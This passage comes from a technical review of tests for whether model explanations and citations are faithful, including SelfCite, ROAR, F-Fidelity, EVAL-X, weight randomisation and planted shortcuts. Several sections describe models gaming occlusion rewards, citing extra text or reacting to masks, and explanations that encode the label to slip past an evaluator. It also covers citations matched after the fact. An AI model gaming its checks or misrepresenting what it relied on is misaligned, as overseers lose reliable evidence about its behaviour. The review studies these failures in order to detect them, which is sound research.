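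CASE also improved results mostly on checks that resemble its training data, which includes reasoning that leads to a different answer, as well as misleading and empty questions. Without the attention block, this training improved Llama's results on the two swap tests, which resemble the data. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, changing only the question altered the answer 23 percent of the time, down from 36 percent. The filler score rose only from 0.042 to 0.078 and the truncation score from 0.029 to 0.037, although both had plenty of room to improve.

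### SelfCite

An occlusion reward can also face a check that involves no occlusion at all. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, trained a language model to cite the sentences in a long document that support each statement it writes. The reward comes from hiding parts of the document:

reward = log P(statement | only the cited sentences) − log P(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

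The reward is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, calculated with log probabilities. If a statement has a probability of 0.3 given only the cited sentences and 0.05 without them, the reward is ln(0.3 ÷ 0.05), or 1.79.

The researchers started with an 8B Llama model that could already write citations. For each statement they sampled ten sets of citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model on 2,000 examples to prefer these citations to its original ones. For the held-out check they used LongBench-Cite, where GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support the statement and whether each one is relevant. An F1 score combines the two judgments:

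| Version | Average F1 | Citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Original model, best of ten | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Trained model | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| Trained model, best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |

The gain of 5.3 points is good evidence that the reward reflects real citation quality, because GPT-4o judged the citations without using the model's probabilities. However, 3.7 of those points came without training, from choosing among the original model's citations. This agrees with Zhou and Shah's finding that optimising an explanation for a fixed model is fairly safe.

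The held-out check also showed that the model had learned a shortcut, which was to cite more text. Citing more sentences usually raises the first term of the reward and lowers the second, and the chosen citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals. When Chuang and colleagues trained on them directly, F1 on HotpotQA, one of the benchmark's five datasets, fell from 64.1 to 60.5, and the average citation across the benchmark grew to 152.9 tokens. To fix this, they added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until both versions cited the same number of sentences, and F1 on HotpotQA rose to 71.5. But with 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, it fell back to 64.4 and the average citation grew to 195.2 tokens. A developer who monitored only the reward could have missed both problems.

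The benchmark is also limited because GPT-4o judges whether a passage supports a statement, not whether the model used the passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call the first citation correctness and the second citation faithfulness. They found that up to 57 percent of citations lacked faithfulness, because a model can write a statement from memory and then find a passage that matches it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found this kind of after-the-fact matching in about one in seven citations on Wikipedia-based questions. Search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from.

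SelfCite's reward is meant to measure whether the model uses the sentences it cites, while its benchmark measures whether those sentences support the answer. The higher F1 therefore shows that training made the citations more helpful to readers, but not that the reward still identifies what the trained model relies on. A tester could check this by changing a fact in a cited sentence, such as a date, and asking the question again. If the model still gives the old date, it probably didn't get it from the sentence it cited.

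## Whether a retrained copy or a second model can judge the explanation

The tests so far run altered inputs through the model being examined, and training can change how that model responds to them. A tester could instead use another model to judge the explanations, either a copy retrained on masked inputs or a separate evaluator. The deployed model then needs no masked fine-tuning, and it can't raise the score just by reacting to masks, as it can with comprehensiveness. But the other model may not use the same evidence as the deployed one.

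### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR, which stands for "remove and retrain". It has five steps:

1. Train a classifier and use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels in each picture, say 30 percent of them, with the average colour.
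3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
5. Repeat with other percentages, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

Removing pixels according to a good ranking should lower accuracy more than removing them at random. The size of the drop depends heavily on whether the model is retrained. With 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures replaced at random, a ResNet-50 scored 0.5 percent without retraining and 63.5 percent with it, compared with 76.7 percent on intact pictures. Most of the drop without retraining therefore didn't come from lost information.

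Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) all did worse than random rankings on three image collections. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients over noisy copies of an image, did far better than random, but ordinary SmoothGrad did not.

### What retraining leaves out

ROAR tests a different model from the one that produced the explanation. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. I don't think this follows, because the fall shows only that the pixels carried information about the label, which the original model may not have used.

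Redundant evidence causes the opposite error. Suppose the film reviews give a star rating in both the headline and the last line, and a classifier uses only the headline. A correct explanation highlights the headline. But when the tester removes the headline and retrains, the new classifier learns to use the last line and accuracy doesn't change, so the explanation seems worthless.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, proposed Recursive ROAR to fix this. It follows the same procedure as the erasure curve in masked fine-tuning, which came later, but the tester also retrains the model after masking each tenth of the tokens. In the example, the retrained classifier uses the last line, so a faithful attribution highlights it and the next round removes it. On artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative and mutually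 redundant, the recursive version gave the same curve as the ideal removal order, while plain ROAR did worse.

Across eight text datasets and two types of model, no attribution method was consistently the most faithful. Integrated gradients required about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and were rarely faithful enough to justify it. But the recursion makes the first complaint worse, because the deployed model determines only the first tenth of the tokens to remove, and retrained models determine the rest.

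*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) points out that the pattern of removal can also reveal the label. Suppose an attribution method always ranks the first word highest in positive reviews and the last word highest in negative ones. After removal, a new classifier can get every label right just from the position of the mask. This high accuracy would count against the explanation under ROAR, but in its favour under a test that keeps the highlighted words and removes the others.

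### Why standard methods did worse than random

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) investigated why ROAR's results conflict with the theory behind popular attribution methods. They reproduced the conflict on three smaller image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (both photographs of everyday objects and animals). The ranking of the three methods also changed between collections. Integrated gradients came last on MNIST but first on STL-10.

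They attribute this to what they call the Sign issue. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with strongly negative scores remain in the image, even though they may be very informative.

Suppose a vertical stroke appears in 40 pictures of a 7 and 60 pictures of a 1. It is the main evidence for a 1, so ROAR removes it from those pictures. In the pictures of a 7 it counts against the answer, so it stays. Before the removal, 40 percent of the pictures with the stroke were 7s. Afterward all of them are, and the retrained classifier can learn this. Accuracy stays high even though the attribution was right about both digits.

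Hooker and colleagues' results provide some support. When they squared the scores, which removes the signs, the basic methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random. The improvement was small, though, so signs probably don't explain the whole difference between the basic methods and the best ones.

Cai and colleagues propose either ranking pixels by the size of their scores regardless of sign, or keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. These are the accuracies with 90 percent of the pixels removed and full retraining:

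| Collection and test | Random (%) | Gradient (%) | SmoothGrad (%) | Integrated gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, remove highest (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, keep highest (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, remove highest | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, keep highest | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10, remove highest | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
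| STL-10, keep highest | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

Integrated gradients comes first on all three collections when the test keeps the highest-ranked pixels, as the researchers expected from theory. But this new test also leaks information about the label. In the example with the stroke, it keeps the stroke in pictures of a 1 and removes it from pictures of a 7, so a visible stroke now always means 1. The leak again raises accuracy, but here higher accuracy improves the explanation's score. The researchers don't test how much of the improvement comes from this leak.

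Fine-tuning the explained model can replace full retraining. The fastest version adjusts only the final layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, and is about 100 times faster than full retraining. With the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest on CIFAR-10, it reached 31.6 percent accuracy, compared with 83.9 percent after full retraining. Part of the gap comes from the shorter training, but the gap also suggests that a fully retrained model learns a lot that the original hadn't. The final-layer version is therefore closer to a test of the original model.

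The evidence that the new tests are more accurate is fairly weak, because Cai and colleagues judge them by whether they produce the expected ranking. On ImageNet, integrated gradients did well on a ResNet50 but hardly better than random on SwinT, a vision transformer. They conclude that the attribution method failed, not the test. They may be right, since they show pictures in which integrated gradients highlights apparently empty areas. But if agreement with theory supports the test and disagreement counts against the attribution method, no result could count against the test.

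The original contradiction didn't fully disappear either. When half of the pixels were kept, the ResNet50's accuracy was 32.4 percent for plain gradients and 38.1 percent for random pixels.

### F-Fidelity

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids training the judging model to infer the label from the mask. It fine-tunes a copy of the deployed classifier on inputs with up to 10 percent of their parts hidden at random. These masks don't depend on any explanation, so their positions carry no information about the label. The same copy can test every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs new models for each. Testing two methods took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR.

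The tester then hides only some of the highlighted parts, chosen at random. With the default settings, the number is:

parts hidden = the smaller of (half of the highlighted parts) and (10 percent of the whole input)

If an explanation highlights 400 of 1,000 image patches, half of them would be 200, but the limit allows the tester to hide only 100. This keeps the amount of masking within the range that the copy was trained on. The tester hides 100 of the 400 at random, measures the fall in accuracy, and averages over 50 such draws. The tester computes a second score the same way, using the patches that the explanation left out.

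Instead of relying on theory to say which explanation is best, Zheng and colleagues made explanations worse by known amounts. They took an attribution method and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of its output with noise, so a good test should rank the six versions in that order. The table shows how well each test did this for ResNet classifiers when it removed important parts. A value of 1 is the correct order and −1 is the exact reverse:

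| Collection and attribution method | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

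ROAR almost exactly reversed the correct order of explanations for Grad-CAM and LayerCAM on CIFAR-100, rating noise above the real explanation. This is stronger evidence against ROAR than a conflict with theory. Zheng and colleagues suggest leaked labels and poor convergence as causes. The shape of the removed area may also contribute to the reversal, because Grad-CAM highlights compact areas while noise is scattered.

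Much of F-Fidelity's advantage comes from hiding only a few parts at a time. In three of the five rows, hiding few parts gave a perfect order even without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped in the two hardest cases, but 0.26 for LayerCAM is still poor. On text, ordinary removal was nearly perfect, and Zheng and colleagues recommend the simpler scores for models that tolerate masking well.

The copy stays fairly close to the original. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's accuracy on intact pictures was 73.2 percent before fine-tuning and 73.1 percent after. With 10 percent of the pixels hidden, the original's accuracy fell to 41.8 percent, while the copy's stayed at 73.0 percent. Heavier masking during fine-tuning made the copy more robust, but its predictions differed more from the original's. The evidence that both models rely on the same parts of a picture is weaker and consists mainly of heat maps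 that look similar.

Adding noise also tests for only one kind of bad explanation. A neat highlight around a cow is wrong if the classifier relied on the grass, even though the highlight isn't noisy. If the copy learned during fine-tuning to use the cow as well, F-Fidelity could give this highlight a good score.

### EVAL-X and explanations that encode the label

Jethani and colleagues leave the original model out of the test. They designed EVAL-X for systems such as INVASE and L2X, which train a selector and a predictor together. EVAL-X is a separate model that learns to predict the true label from inputs in which each feature is hidden with probability 0.5. The tester then gives it only the features the selector chose and measures its accuracy.

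Handwritten digits show most clearly why such a test is needed. L2X classified 96.0 percent of digits correctly from a single pixel of each. Its selector encoded the digit in the pixel's position, for example by choosing one position for every 3 and another for every 8. EVAL-X, which was not trained on this code, scored 11.4 percent on the same pixels, about chance. For REAL-x, which trains its predictor on random masks, accuracy fell only from 93.8 percent with its own predictor to 86.7 percent with EVAL-X.

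The single-pixel images were also unlike EVAL-X's training images, which had about 392 of their 784 pixels visible and would practically never have only one. The verdict on L2X is surely still right, since one pixel isn't normally enough to identify a digit, but the exact score for a very small selection may mean little.

Hsia and colleagues found a way around EVAL-X. They define an explanation as encoding the label if it depends only on the predicted label and the input, with no other information about the model. Suppose a classifier labels this review positive:

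"I expected a dull film, but the acting is superb."

One encoding method highlights the full stop whenever the prediction is positive and the comma whenever it is negative. EVAL-X would detect this, because punctuation is only weakly related to whether a review is positive. Another method highlights "superb" when the prediction is positive and "dull" when it is negative. EVAL-X would predict the same label as the classifier, so the explanation would pass even though the classifier may have relied on neither word.

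Hsia and colleagues tested the second approach on film reviews. For each prediction, they highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data. The classifier's accuracy was 92.5 percent, and they counted an explanation as caught if EVAL-X scored more than 10 percent lower. The results were:

| Tokens highlighted | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
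| EVAL-X accuracy (%) | 61.5 | 77.6 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 92.4 |

EVAL-X detected the explanations of one and five tokens but not those of ten or more. Someone with access to the evaluator can evade detection even more effectively by searching each review for a single token that makes the evaluator predict the desired label.

"Superb" really is evidence for a positive label, so EVAL-X made no mistake in treating it that way. EVAL-X is a reasonable test of whether highlighted features support a label, but it doesn't test whether a particular classifier used them.

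### Judging a model already trained on occlusion

None of these studies tested a model trained with a sensitivity objective, but ROAR's design implies that its scores wouldn't show whether the training had worked. ROAR takes only the rankings from the deployed model. Suppose one film-review classifier has learned to rely on sentence B, while another has only learned to react when a mask hides B. Occlusion ranks B first for both, so ROAR removes B from the same reviews, trains the same kind of new classifier, and gives both explanations the same score, apart from chance.

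EVAL-X has the same limitation. Both methods can still expose a ranking that highlights useless parts of the input, which might happen if a model has learned to react to masks wherever they appear. For ROAR, the tester should retrain with an ordinary loss, because a new model trained with the sensitivity objective could learn the same reaction.

F-Fidelity fine-tunes a copy of the deployed model, so the copy can inherit a learned reaction to masks. The fine-tuning uses true labels, which should weaken that reaction. If the same removal test gives a much lower score on the copy than on the deployed model, while their predictions on intact inputs barely differ, much of the deployed model's score probably came from the reaction to masks. This comparison isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning may also teach the copy to use more of the available evidence, which would lower the score too.

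The masks used to fine-tune the copy would need to match those used in the training being checked. PAPO hides 60 percent of an image, so fine-tuning with at most 10 percent hidden might leave PAPO's effects largely intact. Fine-tuning a copy with heavier masks is practical for a large vision-language model, unlike retraining one from scratch for every attribution method and removal level. Heavier masks make the copy's response to masks more reliable, but they also make the copy less like the deployed model, so the results are less relevant to that model.

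## What randomised weights and planted features can show

Two other kinds of test judge explanations without using any model's response to masked inputs as the standard. Weight randomisation replaces a model's learned weights with random numbers and checks whether its explanations change. Planted-feature tests add a shortcut to the training data, so the tester knows the right explanation in advance.

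### Randomising the weights

An attribution that looks the same on a trained network and on one with random weights can't be explaining what the trained network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this. They randomised a network's layers one after another, starting at the output, and compared the attribution with the original after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest alone. In a related test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, and compared its attributions with those of a network trained on the true labels.

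Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed the weight test. Their maps hardly changed even when no learned weights remained, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

Integrated gradients and input times gradient both multiply something by the pixel values, so the image can remain visible in their maps even when the other factor is noise. On a photograph of a bird, the outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. But randomising the top layers had already scrambled the signs of the scores, so the correlation between the signed scores and the original map fell to about zero.

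### Criticism and repairs

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation did poorly on this test but clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients in an occlusion test with blurred patches. This conflict doesn't show which test is wrong, because occlusion tests have their own problems, as the researchers acknowledge. They also give two arguments that don't depend on occlusion.

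The randomised-weights test favours noisy maps. A method scores better when its maps from the trained and randomised networks are less similar. A common similarity measure falls toward zero when the patches of two maps don't vary together, so a map of random noise gets close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well on the test.

Randomising from the output downward also leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the whole network won't either, whatever the later weights are, and a faithful attribution should give the lake a low score both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose one group of channels has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. When the stronger group pushes the next neuron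 up under random weights, the weaker group has at most about a 3 percent chance of pushing it up by more than the stronger group does.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should only be used to pass or fail methods, not to rank them. Even a fail can depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

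Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages each attribution over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods. The other doesn't compare maps at all. It measures whether the attribution becomes more disorderly when all the weights are random:

score = (entropy after randomising − entropy before) ÷ entropy before

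Here entropy is high when the attribution's values are spread evenly over their range. A faithful attribution should have a positive score. This version of the test ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. It usually ranked random attributions lower than the original test did, but not always last.

The researchers also rated the tests' reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that the repairs improved it unevenly. For one set of attribution methods, the entropy version scored 0.740 on handwritten digits, against 0.600 for the original test. For the same set on ImageNet with a VGG-16 network, the scores were 0.651 and 0.650.

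Every attribution method tested changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all of them passed if the test is read as pass-or-fail. If Binder and colleagues are right that this is the only legitimate reading, the test rules out very little.

A stronger design also compares random networks with each other. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which studies a weather-forecasting model, randomised all the weights with five different seeds. Attributions from two random networks were always more similar to each other than to those from the trained model. The similarity between the random networks' attributions indicates how much of an attribution comes from the input and architecture alone.

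### Why occlusion scores pass almost automatically

A random network's output may hardly depend on its input. Hiding any part of the input then changes almost nothing, and all the occlusion scores are near zero. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found this with LIME and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by masking). Both produced constant maps on a fully randomised ResNet-50, and the paper counted these as having zero similarity to the originals. In *GeoXplain* (2026), RISE maps also became nearly constant when all of a weather model's weights were randomised.

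RISE gave a less clear result in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images. RISE's maps before and after randomisation were almost identical by cosine similarity, although the ranking of patches changed. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps with no negative values, because any two of them score as similar. For another method in the study, the maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the overlap between their top tenths of patches was 0.109, about what chance would give.

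A pass is even weaker evidence that the scores are reliable after occlusion training. In the film-review example, a sensitivity objective could change the leave-one-out scores of A and B from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.8. If a randomised classifier returns about 0.5 for every review, both pairs of scores fall close to zero. The scores therefore pass the check before and after training, although only the original scores rank the sentences correctly. The weights store both the classifier's use of evidence and its learned reaction to masks, so randomising the weights destroys both.

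Occlusion training can therefore hardly affect the result of a weight randomisation check, but only because the result would be the same whether or not the model had learned to react to masks. Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative explanation. After occlusion training, the alternative is a model that reacts to masks, and a random network is not such a model.

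### Whether the scores agree with one another

Another kind of sanity check tests the scores instead of the attributions. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed methods psychologists use to test whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, then graded four attribution methods and an edge detector by replacing pixels with the average colour or random colours.

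They treated each image as a judge that ranks the attribution methods, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in any setting was 0.48, and the edge detector raised it by consistently ranking low. Without the edge detector, the values were:

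| How the tester replaces pixels | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels, most important first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 100 pixels, least important first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The overall rankings also conflicted. The edge detector was among the best methods when the least important pixels were removed first, even though it ignores the classifier. It gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and painting over those areas removes little information.

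Some of the disagreement between images may be genuine, since one attribution method could work better on frogs and another on ships. The results come from a single small classifier, and the researchers present them to illustrate that such scores can be unreliable. But they are a good reason not to trust a deletion score for one image.

A developer could run these tests before and after occlusion training and treat a fall in agreement as a warning. A rise would be harder to interpret because, as Tomsett and colleagues note, a reliable measure isn't necessarily valid. If a model learned to react to masks in the same way on every image, the rankings might become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

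### Planting a shortcut

To test validity, the tester needs to know what the model uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) arranged this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by adding artificial examples to three text datasets, made by inserting invented words into existing texts and setting the label according to those words. In the simplest version, a single word determines the label. In the "token in context" version, that word counts only if a second word is also present. In the "ordered pair" version, the order of two words determines the label.

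They then confirmed that the models used the shortcut. Models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7 percent of new artificial examples right, while models trained on the original data got 50 percent, which is chance. Without this step, a benchmark may penalise a correct attribution. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark with built-in right answers, uses handcrafted models for its tabular data but not for its images. For images, it counts the object and a three-pixel border as the right answer, so an attribution could lose points for correctly showing that a model relied on the background.

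A good attribution should rank the inserted words first. The table shows the share of them that each method found on BERT. LIME was the only masking method, and Bastings and colleagues ran it with two fillers, BERT's token for unknown words and its mask token:

| Dataset and shortcut | LIME, unknown-word token | LIME, mask token | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single word | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
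| SST2, token in context | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 0.77 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, single word | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Toxicity, single word | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The two LIME columns are close to a natural experiment on masked training. During fine-tuning, the models had been exposed to the unknown-word token, partly because the training procedure randomly replaced some words with it, but not to the mask token. LIME did better with the unknown-word token as filler in seven of the nine rows, and the researchers suggest this is because the token was familiar. This supports the view that masked training makes occlusion more accurate, and the right answers used to judge accuracy don't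 come from an occlusion score.

This support is modest, though. The averages are 0.83 and 0.78, more than half of the total difference comes from one row, and each result comes from a single training run. The two tokens may also differ in other ways, since BERT's original training used the mask token.

Gradient size beat LIME on every two-word shortcut. This adds to the suspicion that the erasure test used with masked fine-tuning favours occlusion methods. But gradient size isn't a safe choice in general, because on an LSTM, an older type of network, it found only about half of the inserted words in most of the two-word settings.

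### When nobody knows what to look for

Testers can easily recognise a shortcut they planted themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the tester doesn't know about the shortcut. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a model relied on this signal, they added it to new images and measured how often the prediction changed to that class. They classed a model as relying on the signal if the rate was above 0.85 and as ignoring it if the rate was below 0.1.

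They compared each attribution on tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Attribution method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
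| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The attributions highlighted the tag for models that used it, but also for models that didn't. On dogs, the gradient map matched the tag better for the model that didn't use it. A planted-feature test therefore needs a control model that doesn't use the feature, or attributions will score well for highlighting anything conspicuous. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

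They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who didn't know about the possible signals, the median rating for a model that relied on one was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation. The median with SmoothGrad was still 3 among people who knew about the signals. Only a different kind of explanation, which tests for concepts the user names in advance, lowered the median to 2.

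None of these attributions used occlusion, so the numbers don't show how well occlusion would have done. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals. Someone who already suspects the tag can check more directly by adding it to a picture than by using any attribution, and this doesn't require a mask.

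### An experiment with four models

Researchers could use a planted shortcut to compare the effects of the three kinds of occlusion training directly, as in the design proposed below. The closest published work is *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, which trains models to ignore planted decoys and measures their accuracy on the group of inputs where they do worst. It tests something like the invariance objective but doesn't compare it with the other two.

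A single-word shortcut would be too easy, because LIME found it 98 percent of the time on SST2 with either filler. The token-in-context version leaves more room for improvement. Each artificial review would contain three invented words:

- a label word, with one version for positive reviews and another for negative ones
- a context word, without which the label word means nothing
- a neutral word, which appears equally often with both labels

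Some ordinary reviews would contain the label word or the context word alone and keep their usual labels. The researchers would then follow these steps:

1. Fine-tune four copies of BERT. One gets ordinary training and one gets masking augmentation. One gets a sensitivity objective, with the mask token replacing random words. One gets an invariance objective, with the mask token replacing the context word. A developer could easily judge that word irrelevant, because it doesn't indicate either label.
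2. Confirm without masks that each model uses the shortcut. Exchanging one label word for the other should reverse the answer, but only when the context word is present.
3. Compute leave-one-out scores with the mask token, which is the trained filler, and again with random ordinary words from other reviews, which no model met as a filler in training.
4. Repeat everything with invented words that have no relation to the labels, as a control for false alarms.

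The correct scores are known in advance. If a model is almost certain on the full review, replacing the label word or the context word with an ordinary word should lower its confidence by about 0.5 on average, because the rest of the review matches the label only half the time. Replacing the neutral word should have no effect.

The sensitivity objective can't push the label word's score much above 0.5. When that word is hidden, the remaining text doesn't indicate which label is right, so the model's average confidence in the right label is 0.5 whatever it does. But when the neutral word is hidden, the model can still see the label word and give the opposite answer. Its confidence in the right label could then fall by nearly 1, which would rank the neutral word above the label word.

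The invariance objective could instead teach the model that a mask next to a label word means the context word was there, much as the predictor in the café example learned that a zero meant warm weather. The context word would then score near zero when replaced by the mask token and about 0.5 when replaced by an ordinary word.

The three views predict different results:

| Training | Checks are unsound on any model | Masked training makes checks valid | A trained check stops measuring |
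|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Wrong scores that change with the filler | Wrong scores with the mask token | Roughly right scores with both fillers |
| Masking augmentation | Still wrong, at least with ordinary words | Right scores with the mask token | Little distortion, because of the true labels |
| Sensitivity | Still wrong, at least with ordinary words | Right scores only if true labels on masked copies outweigh the reward | Neutral word scores high with the mask token only |
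| Invariance | Still wrong, at least with ordinary words | Right scores only if true labels on masked copies outweigh the penalty | Context word scores near zero with the mask token only |

The strength of the objectives could determine the outcome, as it did for PAPO, so the researchers should try several weights for them and several random seeds. They should report the scores as well as the ranking, because training could inflate the neutral word's score to 0.4 and still leave the other two words ranked higher.

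A result on BERT with invented words might not carry over to photographs, or to large models trained by reinforcement learning. A developer also can't plant a shortcut in a finished model without changing it. In practice, the developer could train a second model with the same occlusion objective and a planted shortcut, and trust the deployed model's scores only as far as the two models seem alike.
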